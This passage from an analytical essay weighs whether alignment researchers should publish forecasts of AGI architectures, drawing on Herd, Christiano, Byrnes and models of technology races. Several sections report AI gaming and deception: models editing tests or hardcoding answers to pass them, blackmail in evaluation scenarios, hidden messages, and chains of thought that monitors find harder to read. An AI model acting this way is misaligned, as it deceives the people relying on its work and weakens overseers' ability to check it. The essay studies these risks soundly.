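Herd's best-known remark on the subject comes from a later post, written after the release of o1, in which he explained why AGI might be closer than most people thought. "Convincing predictions are also blueprints for progress," he wrote, so he had hesitated to set out his argument clearly. He did so anyway because, he argued, any team that thought seriously about how to make language models more useful would soon see the same things, and more talented teams were doing so all the time. He now thought it more important for alignment researchers to take short timelines seriously than to hide what they knew and hope that nobody would work it out.

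The remark is true of predictions that convince people by explaining a mechanism, as Herd's did, but less true of forecasts that rest on a trend. People may conclude from a graph of steadily rising test scores that AGI is near without learning how to build it.

Even then, Herd did not publish everything. He said that agents lacked a better memory, among other things, and that it would be fairly easy to provide, but he offered the details only by private message. He added that nobody would need a doctorate in neuroscience to work them out. He was now naming the missing component but withholding the method, one of the levels of detail described earlier. In April 2025 he published a post about how memory would change the alignment of such systems, without explaining how to build it.

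Herd now increasingly suspects that alignment researchers should actively help build humanlike language-model agents, because he thinks other kinds of AGI would be much harder to align. He has not started doing so because he has not yet received enough careful criticism of the idea to know whether it is wishful thinking. He also says he would stop all AGI development if he could.

### Whether silence bought time

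Christiano doubts that one person's silence could have delayed these ideas much. By his account, chain of thought appeared several times independently within two months of the release of GPT-3 in 2020, and people at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model. He says several people also independently developed tools like AutoGPT, which became popular before they worked well.

Christiano worked at OpenAI, so he is well placed to say what people there were discussing, but his account is a recollection rather than a history of the technique. The events of 2023 fit his account well. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and both AutoGPT and BabyAGI were public by early April. According to Herd, the first version of BabyAGI took about three days to build, and GPT-4 wrote all of its code. People who can build a prototype that quickly were probably waiting for a better model rather than for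 someone to explain the idea.

If so, the counterfactual lead of an earlier article by Herd would have been very short. Suppose the article had led somebody to build AutoGPT on the day GPT-4 came out, instead of up to four weeks later. The 2 per cent chance used earlier for builders acting on an obscure author's prediction gives an expected speed-up of 0.02 × 28 days, or about half a day. The prediction turned out to be correct, so this figure needs no discount for the chance that it was wrong. AutoGPT was a prototype that could do little useful work, so the effect on the arrival of AGI would have been smaller.

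Companies took much longer to make full use of chain of thought. Christiano thinks the technique failed to spread in 2020 because few people had access to GPT-3 and it did not yet work very well. Researchers presented a paper on chain of thought at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, and OpenAI released o1, which used it systematically, two years later. A commenter on Herd's later post cited this gap as evidence that even a straightforward idea can take years to become a reliable product.

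About four years passed between the first discoveries and the first model that depended on them. A well-known researcher with a striking demonstration might have shortened that period, but it is hard to say by how much, because the models were improving throughout and part of the delay may have been the time they took to become good enough to benefit. Still, someone who understood in 2020 that companies should train models to reason at length, and knew how to do it, had an idea with a possible lead of years rather than weeks. Given the effect on AI progress that Tillman describes, that person would have had a much stronger reason than Herd to keep quiet.

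Judging secrecy by the ideas that several people found also leaves out any that stayed secret. If one person had an important idea in 2020, told nobody, and nobody else has thought of it since, it would not appear in Christiano's account or anyone else's.

The case is therefore most informative about ideas that are easy to test. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could try chain of thought by typing a few sentences, and some of the people who discovered it worked outside the AI companies. They would have found it even if every alignment researcher had kept quiet. A new learning principle taken from the brain would be harder to find by accident, because a person would have to understand it, write the code and train a system before seeing any benefit.

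### The safety that people expected

Christiano and Herd both thought agents made from language models would be easier to align than most other kinds of AGI. Both began their arguments with how the agents were built.

In the summer of 2023 Christiano called such agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. When a person gives AutoGPT a goal, it takes individual steps that people would rate highly based on their understanding of the goal. The language model's predictions of what people would do affect every step, so the agent should avoid plans that people would find unacceptable. Nobody has to turn the goal into a score. This matters because a system trained to get a high score may do so in a way its makers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Christiano thought it now looked possible for agents to become as useful as humans before any serious reward hacking appeared.

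He gave two further reasons. A well-designed agent can do a given job with a weaker language model, which he thought was less likely to learn to deceive its makers. Splitting a complicated task into parts people understand makes it easier to see what the system is doing and gives them more places to intervene.

Herd had similar hopes. The user could include goals such as avoiding harm and accepting correction, written in plain English, and the program could keep repeating them to the model. It could also compare each plan with those goals and call for a human when something looked wrong. People could read much of the agent's thinking because it would be in English, although the transcripts would soon be too long to search without other tools. He most liked that the method applied to systems people would probably build anyway. Most other promising proposals required a different kind of training,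 and he did not see who would pay for it.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini drew the same conclusion in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. They argued that these agents behave predictably because of their architecture. They pointed out that people specify such an agent's goals in ordinary language, and that the system stores them in a form people can read.

Herd listed several ways this could go wrong. A model might hide messages in its text, or its written reasoning might differ from the processing that produced it. The agent might gradually reinterpret its goals as it learned. Developers might replace English with a more efficient internal language. He considered the approach a large improvement on existing plans but not a complete solution.

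### The objection about training

A critic in the discussion of Christiano's argument thought Christiano had the wrong kind of agent in mind. The critic said AutoGPT did not really work, and knew of no fair test in which splitting a task among several model calls beat a single good prompt. The critic thought the fastest way to get capable agents would be to train them end to end, by giving the model a whole complicated task and rewarding it for the result. The critic expected developers to do this, and thought it was one of the worst ways for AI to develop if people wanted to align it.

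Another participant offered Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, as a counterexample to the point about splitting tasks. Voyager uses several separate components around a language model. Its developers tried removing parts of this structure and found that they mattered. The critic agreed that this was a good example, but still thought a company like OpenAI would solve the problem mostly with reinforcement learning.

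Christiano expected a growing gap between models that answered at once, models that reasoned in writing and models that also used tools, and he was willing to bet on this trend. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked. He also predicted that models trained this way would still use reasoning steps that at least looked understandable to people.

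The table compares these expectations with the position in late 2026.

| Expectation in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People will give agents their goals in ordinary language | They do, but agents don't always pursue the goals as intended |
| Agents will reason in text that people can read | Leading models mostly do, but some recent ones are harder to monitor |
| Rewarding agents for whole tasks will add little | Developers rely on such rewards heavily, and the gains have been large |
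| Agents will be as useful as people before reward hacking becomes serious | Leading models already cheat on some programming tasks |

Written reasoning became more important, as Christiano predicted, and developers improved it the way the critic expected, by using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models such as o1.

Christiano's own plan had included a training step in which an agent would think a problem through at length, and developers would then train the model to reach the same result more directly. For this he favoured what he called process-based reinforcement learning, in which an overseer scores an action by how sensible it looks, not by its results. He thought this was about as safe as training a model to imitate people, but saw a good chance that it would not be competitive. In that case, developers would need new techniques or would have to take some account of outcomes.

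This difference in training undermines much of the argument for safety. Under process-based training, an agent that edits the test it is supposed to pass gets a low score, because an overseer can see that this is not a sensible way to fix a program. If developers reward the agent whenever the test passes, the same step can get a high score, even though the agent may have the same loop, memory and tools. Christiano's agent was safe because each step had to look right to people, and a reward for results removes that requirement.

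### Reward hacking in practice

Leading models have since cheated on programming tasks in this way, either by changing the tests or by writing code that returns the expected answers for the test cases without solving the general problem. An agent guided at each step by what people would approve of should do neither, since few people who ask for a working program would accept one that only appears to work.

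Rewarding results is a likely cause, because both tricks can raise the score. Imitation may also contribute, since models learned from code written by people, who sometimes take the same shortcuts. If so, Christiano's argument has a second weakness, because he relied on imitation to keep agents' behavior close to what people would accept.

Part of his forecast is defensible, because agents are already very useful, particularly in programming, and a faked test does far less harm than the loss of control he worried about. But the cheating has appeared in leading models that people already use for real work, and anyone who relies on their code now has to check for it.

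### What the prediction was worth to alignment researchers

Readable reasoning has held up better. The critic expected models to do more of their reasoning internally as they improved, making the written version a less faithful record. A later participant replied that transformers were still bad at combining even two facts without writing anything down. The critic answered that models get most questions right when they have to reply immediately, and need to write out their reasoning only for the hardest ones. Both points still hold to some extent in late 2026. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face learned a lot from the models' chains of thought, but some recent system cards (the reports companies publish with new models) contain signs that monitoring is becoming less reliable.

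People give agents their goals in ordinary language, as Herd expected. In his 2024 review, he thought the biggest advantage of these agents was that developers train language models to follow instructions as intended. But an agent can understand what people want and still not do it, as the blackmail in Kutasov and colleagues' tests suggests.

The prediction was a good guide to which methods alignment researchers could use on the new systems, but not to which dangers they could ignore. A researcher who believed it in 2021 and chose projects accordingly would have done very well to work on reading the chain of thought, which became one of the main ways of monitoring AI systems. Work on how to word an agent's goals and check its plans would also have been useful. But the researcher might well have mistakenly put reward hacking aside as a problem for some other kind of AI.

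The forecasters predicted the components of these agents and how they would fit together, but they were much less successful at predicting what developers would reward, which is also a main part of an AI system's design. Their forecast would have been more useful if they had specified which of the expected safety properties came from the components and which depended on the training. Readable reasoning came partly from the transformer, which has to write down its longer calculations, and much of it remained after the training changed. The expectation of little reward hacking depended on agents continuing to act as people would, and it became doubtful once developers began to reward agents for results.

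## Weighing the gain in safety against the loss of time

To weigh how much a forecast helps alignment research against the preparation time lost, an author needs to measure both in the same unit. The chance that the first AGI will be safe is suitable, because it increases with better alignment methods and with more time to prepare.

### The combined calculation

In the earlier worked example, a forecaster who is right 80 per cent of the time raised the chance of success from 28 to 32 per cent. That gain of 4 percentage points requires the whole alignment field to act on the forecast. Suppose that a tenth of the field would produce a tenth of the gain, and that each month of lost preparation lowers the chance of success by 0.5 percentage points, although nobody has measured either figure.

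A leading figure who publishes the forecast brings AGI forward by 0.96 months on average, which subtracts 0.48 points. If 10 per cent of alignment researchers act on it, they add 0.4 points. An obscure author who publishes the same forecast loses much less time but reaches only 1 per cent of researchers. The leading figure could instead send it privately to the same 10 per cent. We assume that builders would then be as unlikely to act on it as on the obscure author's post.

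| How the forecast spreads | Researchers who act | Chance that builders act | Gain (points) | Loss (points) | Net (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading figure publishes | 10% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| Obscure author publishes | 1% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.03 | +0.01 |
| Leading figure tells researchers privately | 10% | 2% | 0.40 | 0.03 | +0.37 |

Both columns already allow for the 20 per cent chance that the forecast is wrong. The leading figure does slightly more harm than good by publishing and a fair amount of good by telling researchers privately. The obscure author has almost no effect either way.

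If builders were certain to act on the forecast whenever it was true, the loss would be 0.8 × 4 months × 0.5 = 1.6 points. If all alignment researchers acted on it, the gain would be 4 points. Sharing the forecast therefore helps when the fraction of researchers who act on it, divided by the chance that builders do, is more than 0.4. This ratio is 0.33 for the leading figure who publishes, which is too low, but 0.5 for the obscure author and 5 for private circulation. Fame attracts builders as well as researchers, so it doesn't help by itself. Private circulation stops being worthwhile only if leaks raise the chance that builders act above 25 per cent.

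The result in the example changes most when researchers have a neutral method that works fairly well on either architecture. The forecast is then worth only 0.7 points to the whole field. The leading figure who publishes gains 0.07 points and still loses 0.48, and the obscure author now also does slightly more harm than good. Private circulation still helps, but only if the chance that builders act on the forecast is below about 4 per cent. So the decision depends mainly on how well the author reaches safety researchers compared with builders, and on how good a method those researchers would use without the forecast.

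Other assumptions matter when the margin is this narrow. If AI has halved the time builders need to rediscover an idea, the lead is two months and the leading figure loses only 0.24 points by publishing, so publication does more good than harm. But if researchers who backed the wrong method can still switch late, with half the usual chance of success, the forecast is worth 2 points to the field and the leading figure gains only 0.2.

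The two possible forecasts also have very different effects, which the averages obscure. Researchers in the example expect architecture A. If the forecast is A, they carry on as before and gain nothing. If it is B, those who switch methods raise their chance of success from about 15 to 25 per cent. A leading figure who publishes a forecast of B therefore gains about 1.05 points and loses about 0.38, because B is less likely to be correct. Publishing looks much better for a surprising forecast if the lead is still four months. But the lead is probably longer, since builders would be surprised too, and at about 11 months the loss would equal the gain.

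### What a month of preparation is worth

With the leading figure in the first calculation, the gain in safety equals the loss of time if a month is worth about 0.42 points. The assumed value of 0.5 is close enough to this that it needs checking.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) provides a rough check. It puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under a plan with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75 per cent with almost no dedicated effort. Dividing the 68-point difference by 120 months gives 0.57 points a month. This average is probably too high because it attributes the effects of the cooperation and extra effort to time alone. The first few months might still reduce the risk more than the later ones.

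In a forum debate about pausing AI, one participant thought a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could roughly halve the risk. The worked example starts with a 72 per cent chance of failure, so halving it over five years would reduce it by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Another participant put the whole risk at 4 per cent and doubted that a year's pause would reduce it much, because safety research needs feedback from technology in use. On that view, an extra month would reduce the risk very little, but a forecast can't reduce it much either, because there is so little risk to remove.

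Some of the people who forecast the shortest timelines want much more time. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The proposal would also force AI companies to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries, so it doesn't show how much the group values the delay alone.

For some research, it may be wrong to assume that every lost month does the same harm. One alignment researcher describes a simplified case in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Large teams can do 900 of them in parallel. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, losing one year does no harm but losing two is fatal, even if the delay allows all 900 years of parallel work to be finished.

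Nobody knows where such a threshold actually lies. For a loss of a few weeks, it still makes sense to use an average value for time, understood as the chance that those weeks would have made the difference. Valuing a month at 0.5 percentage points means assuming a 1 in 200 chance that an extra month would turn failure into success. The example does weaken a common defence of mixed research, that it advances alignment more than capabilities. If many people could do the alignment work quickly later on, it may not be worth the time lost.

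### Time lost now and time returned later

In 2023, Christiano doubted that speeding up AI always means less time overall. He argued that evaluators should share more of what they knew about language-model agents, and he expected this to attract investment. But he thought agents had an overhang, meaning unused potential that allows a sudden jump in capability later. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot for performance, a little extra money could later produce a large, sudden improvement. Earlier investment would use up the easy improvements before then.

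He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would give back half a day later on, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He thought an extra day once AI systems were very powerful would be worth about twice as much as a day now, and in many cases more. Measured in days at their present value, the net effect is therefore −1 + (0.5 × 2) = 0.

His range allows very different answers. In the table, a negative number means that speeding up by a day does harm.

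| Days returned later | Later day worth 1 present day | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano had two main reasons for valuing later days more. He expected technical work on risk to grow enormously as systems became dangerous, because researchers could then study failures in the laboratory, on systems close to the ones they feared. He also thought governments respond mostly to what AI can already do. For policy, he considered one day in 2023 far better than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. That would put policy work in the right-hand column.

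Alignment research that must be done in a fixed order belongs nearer the left-hand column. If a problem takes 25 years from start to finish, a day at the end is worth no more than a day at the beginning, and speeding up is harmful across Christiano's whole range.

He illustrated the overhang with an imagined history in which humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. He thought this would have reduced the risk because developers would already have been spending heavily and could not have made further progress just by spending much more. A later explosion in AI capability might then have been several times slower. Events since 2023 can't settle whether he was right, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have improved if companies had invested less in agents earlier.

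For the leading figure who publishes, the first calculation assumed that none of the lost time comes back. If one lost day in twelve came back and counted double, the loss would fall from 0.48 to 0.40 points, equal to the gain. At Christiano's central estimate, the loss would disappear. Yet he would have hesitated to speed up agents deliberately to improve safety, and he strongly discouraged others from trying. Capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements, so he thought a safety researcher's time spent on them would achieve little.

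### Information about abilities and information about designs

Christiano was much more confident about publishing what existing models could and couldn't do. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. He thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent. Companies that underestimate their models may protect them too weakly against theft, or wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments may also wait to act until they are taken by surprise.

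He expected the harm to be smaller, partly because the people pushing hardest to scale up AI were already running short of computing power and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm would add less and less. Builders who worked with language models every day also had a good sense of the models' strengths and weaknesses, so a published evaluation would mostly inform people outside the companies.

Other safety researchers seem to have shared this view. In 2023 a grant-maker planning to fund better measurements of language models asked 47 senior people in the field whether the funding would do more good than harm. The grant-maker told them that the work would probably bring superhuman AI closer. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative, though 11 said their first instinct was that the question was complicated. The grant-maker chose whom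 to ask, and the question concerned only measurements of ability.

Christiano's ratio may not apply to a prediction of a new paradigm. Builders already know roughly what their own models can do, but they don't know which new learning principle will work, so a correct prediction of it could tell them more than any evaluation. The prediction would probably do less for governments, because officials can see a demonstration of a dangerous ability, and there would be nothing to demonstrate yet. Few people would be working on the new paradigm, so the first extra money and staff could speed it up a lot.

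Christiano's case also drew on his belief that agents made from language models were unusually safe, though he thought the value of understanding AI's abilities was reason enough by itself. Someone who predicts brain-like AGI and agrees with Byrnes about its dangers can't use the argument about safe agents.

His reasoning about overhangs does give one argument for publishing a neglected idea. He pointed out that the average return across all forms of AI progress must be zero, because speeding up everything by a day brings everything forward by a day. Areas that already receive heavy investment return less than the average, and neglected areas, which companies can expand quickly later, return more. On this argument, an unpopular paradigm should return a lot of time, but only if early work makes the later jump smaller, and that depends on what is holding builders back.

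### Which bottleneck comes last

Byrnes discusses a similar argument in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*. Some people want the endgame, the last stage before AGI, to begin soon. They reason that builders would then have less spare computing power, so AI would improve more gradually and safety researchers would have more time to react.

He objects that people who argue this way have to guess which bottlenecks builders will meet and in what order, as well as the order of the bottlenecks in safety research. He considers this very difficult. Publishing a correct idea about an algorithm can have opposite effects depending on the order.

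| What builders obtain last | Likely effect of publishing the algorithm now |
|---|---|
| The algorithm, while their computing power is still growing | AGI comes sooner, but with less spare computing power and perhaps a smaller jump |
| The algorithm, when they already have more than enough computing power | AGI comes sooner, and the jump is about as large |
| Enough computing power | AGI comes no sooner, and researchers have longer to study the algorithm |
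| Another component that nobody has invented | AGI comes no sooner, but builders can finish quickly once they have that component |

Only the first row matches the argument for haste. In the third row, publication has almost no downside and safety researchers benefit. In the fourth, an early idea shortens the final stage of development, because builders already have the rest of the system when the last component arrives.

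Byrnes gives neuroscience as an example. Kaj Sotala, who had made an argument of this kind, considered a better understanding of the brain harmful because it would shorten the endgame. Byrnes asks why Sotala could not just as well have said that people need it now, so that the endgame starts sooner. The general argument supports both conclusions, and the choice between them depends on whether neuroscience or something else comes last.

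Byrnes puts himself in the second row for the paradigm he expects, because he thinks builders already have more than enough computing power. In Christiano's terms, the number of days returned would be near zero, and the leading figure's full loss of 0.48 points would remain. Christiano's central estimate could still be reasonable for agents in 2023, when money, staff and computing power all limited companies at once, but it shouldn't be used as a general discount on lost time.

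One commenter argued that waiting could reduce the share of research that goes to safety, a reason for haste unrelated to spare computing power. If AI will soon do most research, and three companies have the strongest models, one of which mainly cares about safety, then about a third of the automated research might go to safety. If two more large companies and three start-ups catch up during a two-year wait, and none of them cares much about safety, the share falls to about an eighth. The commenter listed several assumptions, including that AI systems can do useful alignment research before they become dangerous. Anyone applying this argument to an architecture prediction would also have to consider whether publishing the prediction would help the start-ups catch up.

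### Models of technology races

The calculations so far include only the harm from lost time. A prediction might also change how carefully builders work. Economists and political scientists study this with models of races in which each competitor can gain speed by giving up safety.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that giving competitors more information can make a race more dangerous. In the paper's model, each team's ability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner then builds a safe AI with probability equal to its own s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

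A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is no better to it than a disaster. Each team picks the level of safety that suits it best, given how the others behave. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1.

| Maximum ability (μ) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
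|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

When each team knows only its own ability, the weak teams take the risks. A reckless team therefore wins only if the other team is weak too, which becomes rare as μ grows. When the teams know both abilities, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind, however able they both are, and this happens more often than both teams being weak.

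The pattern changes when the teams dislike each other less. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own ability and 42 per cent if each also knows the others'. Disaster is still least likely when no team knows any team's ability, including its own.

The assumption that the highest score always wins matters a lot. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces it with a chance of winning that depends on the size of the lead. A state that is ahead by d in performance wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, luck alone decides. With a lead of 0.5, the leader wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if m is 6.

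With μ at 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, they found that public knowledge of abilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m, the decisiveness of the race, was above about 6. In less decisive races, cutting corners adds too little to a state's chance of winning to justify the risk, even for close rivals. Public knowledge then helps, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. Learning only one's own ability did not reduce the risk at any level of decisiveness.

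Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was slightly behind, and the American government gave its delayed satellite programme higher priority. Secrecy caused the harm in the missile race, where the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal and American planners, believing they were far behind, built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, not to test it.

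Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's safety also matters, each side gets less of the benefit of its own care, and the overall risk rises. In a plain-language summary, they advise readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

More recent work suggests that secrecy can also make it harder for AI firms to stop or slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms and finds that when the risk of disaster is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't see clearly whether their rivals have stopped, the model predicts a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the others will give up first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder for two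 firms to keep to a slower pace.

### From rivals' progress to designs

These models are about who knows how far each competitor has got, whereas an architecture prediction is about what to build. For example, an outside researcher who predicts that AGI will need a certain kind of memory reveals nothing about which company is ahead. So we can't infer from these models alone that publishing an architecture prediction is safe in an indecisive race or dangerous in a decisive one.

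A prediction could still change the conditions assumed in the models. Armstrong and colleagues include a case in which teams don't know their own ability, because AI developers know their resources but not which routes lead to AI. A convincing prediction of the route would let each team judge how well placed it is. In their model, the danger is always greater when each team knows its own ability than when none does.

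It might also make the race more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when researchers are searching a wide space of ideas, and high decisiveness when they can see how more effort leads to success. They give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States knew enough to forecast how long the bombs would take, and it drastically increased its spending. If a prediction of AGI's architecture removed a similar uncertainty, companies might take more risks as well as finish sooner. The 0.5 points a month would not include the harm from that extra risk-taking.

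Competitors may need only a hint to change their plans. OpenAI has reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites this as evidence that AI companies react to signs of progress. The rumours concerned a mathematical result, not a design for AGI, but OpenAI's response suggests that a prediction could lead AGI builders to change their plans if they thought somebody was already acting on it.

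Ding's own model resembles the combined calculation, because a single disclosure reaches both defenders and a competitor. In the model, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous ability and decides whether to warn the public. If it does, defenders fix the weakness. The warning contains no technical instructions, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up to catch it. Laboratories that would lose the most if a rival sped up stay silent more often.

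Adding a confidential channel can sharply reduce how often a public warning makes the rival speed up, which agrees with the advantage of private circulation in the earlier figures. Paying laboratories to give warnings, however, can make the rival speed up more often. Over part of the range, doubling a laboratory's total benefit from warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one provokes the rival, so the rival speeds up four times as often.

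Ding shows that if the laboratory benefits from warning only through a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt it, its voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk even though they sometimes provoke the rival, because otherwise it would have kept quiet. With outside rewards, the laboratory might also give warnings that increase the risk. Someone who publishes an architecture prediction may gain a reputation for foresight, a grant or a job at an AI company, which makes the decision to publish weaker evidence that the author expects it to make AGI safer.

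## Predictions that change which systems get built

People choose what to build partly by what they expect to work. If enough builders come to believe that one design leads to AGI, they will put money and staff into it, and it may come first for that reason. The calculations so far leave out this effect because they treat the architecture of the first AGI as a fact for forecasters to discover. The effect gives someone who thinks a safer design is possible another reason to publish, which is to persuade builders to choose it.

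### A tree of technologies

Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, describes AI research as a game on a tree of technologies:

1. The players begin with a few technologies and unlock others. They unlock a technology faster if they already have its most important prerequisites.
2. At the far end of the tree are designs for superintelligent AI. Some are safe and some are dangerous.
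3. The players want different things. Academics want to unlock as much as possible, companies want whatever makes money, and hasty players want the nearest superintelligent design of either kind. Others want a safe one but find it hard to coordinate.
4. As soon as somebody unlocks one of these designs, the hastiest players start building it. You win if the first one is safe.

A strong player should take the shortest path to a safe design without passing too close to a dangerous one. Steiner advises weak players, who can't choose the path for everyone else, to work out where the dominant paradigm is likely to end up and do research that helps the safe designs there more than the dangerous ones. Most alignment researchers outside the large companies are weak players in this sense, so to follow this advice they need to predict how AGI will be built.

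One reader of Steiner's post had pictured research as filling two fuel tanks, one for capabilities and one for alignment. Each finding adds something to both, and the aim is to fill the alignment tank first. A finding's value then depends only on how much it adds to each tank, whereas in Steiner's game it also depends on the rest of the tree.

Suppose a safe design and a dangerous one both need a new kind of memory. An author who already knows how to make it can publish now or keep quiet, in which case builders will invent it in six years. How publishing affects which design gets built depends on how much other work each one needs.

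| Other work needed | Author keeps quiet | Author publishes now |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design 5 years, dangerous design 3 years; both can start now | Both are ready in year 6 | Dangerous design is ready in year 3, safe design in year 5 |
| Safe design 3 years, dangerous design 5 years; both can start now | Both are ready in year 6 | Safe design is ready in year 3, dangerous design in year 5 |
| Safe design 5 years, dangerous design 3 years; neither can start without the memory | Dangerous design is ready in year 9, safe design in year 11 | Dangerous design is ready in year 3, safe design in year 5 |

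In the first case, publication leads to a bad outcome, because the missing memory was holding back the dangerous design while safety researchers caught up. The same publication has a good outcome in the second case. In the third, it doesn't change the order in which the designs are built, but it removes six years in which somebody might have changed that order.

Real players can't tell which designs are safe. One commenter on Steiner's post argued that if the computers of 2023 were too weak for any AI to take over, every design was safe for the time being. Another thought the hardware was already more than powerful enough for a dangerous AI and only the right algorithm was missing.

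People also change their minds about which technologies are dangerous and which are beneficial. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, discusses Bostrom's proposal to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In the 2002 paper that introduced the idea, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today, and recommends that independent people regularly reassess such classifications.

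An alignment researcher who has AGI in mind could affect which systems get built, for good or harm, much more than the size of the field suggests, if Steiner's estimates are right. Steiner estimated that roughly 300,000 people were working on AI and 300 on alignment. But only about 50 papers at a major machine-learning conference in 2022 dealt with making deep learning robust, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of that subfield. Few of those papers were about anything like AGI, and Steiner guessed that a researcher who did have AGI in mind was one of about ten.

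### Whether alignment research shapes designs

*The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach* (Berg, 2023) presented the alignment research agenda of the company AE Studio. One commenter on the agenda agreed that future AI might look nothing like current systems, but argued that researchers should not therefore work only on methods that treat an AI as a black box and suit any design. When researchers show that an alignment technique is promising, or that it has limits nobody can remove, they affect whether builders include it. So researchers who work on a particular design help decide what future systems look like, as well as making an assumption about them.

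An AE Studio researcher replied that this was possible and worth attempting, though there were "a lot of hoops to go through". Given the uncertainty, the researcher wanted to assume as little as possible about the design and to state clearly any assumptions the work needed. AE Studio was also interested in helping develop provably safe architectures, even though they seemed less competitive at the time. The exchange prompted the commenter to write up the prediction, described earlier, that AGI will combine several kinds of neural-network block.

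Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a clear case of alignment research changing what companies build. Steiner points out that Christiano worked on it for alignment before profit-seeking researchers took it up. Companies adopted it because it also improved their products. Steiner partly accepts that such research is less dangerous because a technique good enough to make bad AI feasible should also be good enough to make good AI. But the research can also make larger models more profitable before anyone knows how to make them safe.

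This precedent is encouraging for safety techniques that builders already have a commercial reason to want, but it is much weaker evidence that they would adopt a safer architecture that required them to give something up.

### Architectures that nobody can make safe

Researchers might also discover that a promising architecture can't be made safe. In *On unfixably unsafe AGI architectures* (2020), Byrnes calls an AGI unfixably unsafe if its builders could solve the problem only by going back a long way and taking a different path, or if no safer architecture exists.

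Byrnes's example is an AGI that wants to do what its human overseer would want. As it learns more about people and the world, its concept of what the overseer would want changes, and may eventually stop matching what the builders meant. Byrnes doesn't know whether this would happen or whether it could be fixed. Builders could confine the AGI or supervise it closely, but these measures might work only by making it less capable, and somebody would then be tempted to build the unrestricted version.

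Byrnes lists four conditions under which people would probably fail to coordinate against building such a system. These are in the right-hand column of the table. Their opposites, in the left-hand column, are the conditions under which a public warning is most likely to work.

| | Warning is more likely to put builders off | Warning is more likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Work remaining | Years of research, which few groups could do | Almost none: anyone can run open code on ordinary hardware |
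| Argument that the design is unsafe | Simple and conclusive | Complex and uncertain |
| Testing a proposed fix | Cheap and safe | Difficult, because the fix may only delay the failure |
| Safer alternative | About as far along | Non-existent, or many years behind |

The more groups can build the system, the more likely it is that at least one will ignore the warning. If each group independently has a 5 per cent chance of ignoring it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 23 per cent with five groups and more than 99 per cent with 100.

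A warning that a design would produce a dangerous AGI can also attract builders, because it includes the prediction that the design would produce an AGI. A builder may believe that prediction but reject the claim that nobody can make the system safe, especially if the argument for that claim is hard to follow. One commenter hoped for a voluntary ban like the one on human cloning. Byrnes replied that cloning brings little personal benefit once everyone scorns it, whereas an AGI builder can hope to solve the safety problem and gain money, power and respect. Even a careful altruist might try a design with poor odds if other people seemed certain to try it with worse ideas.

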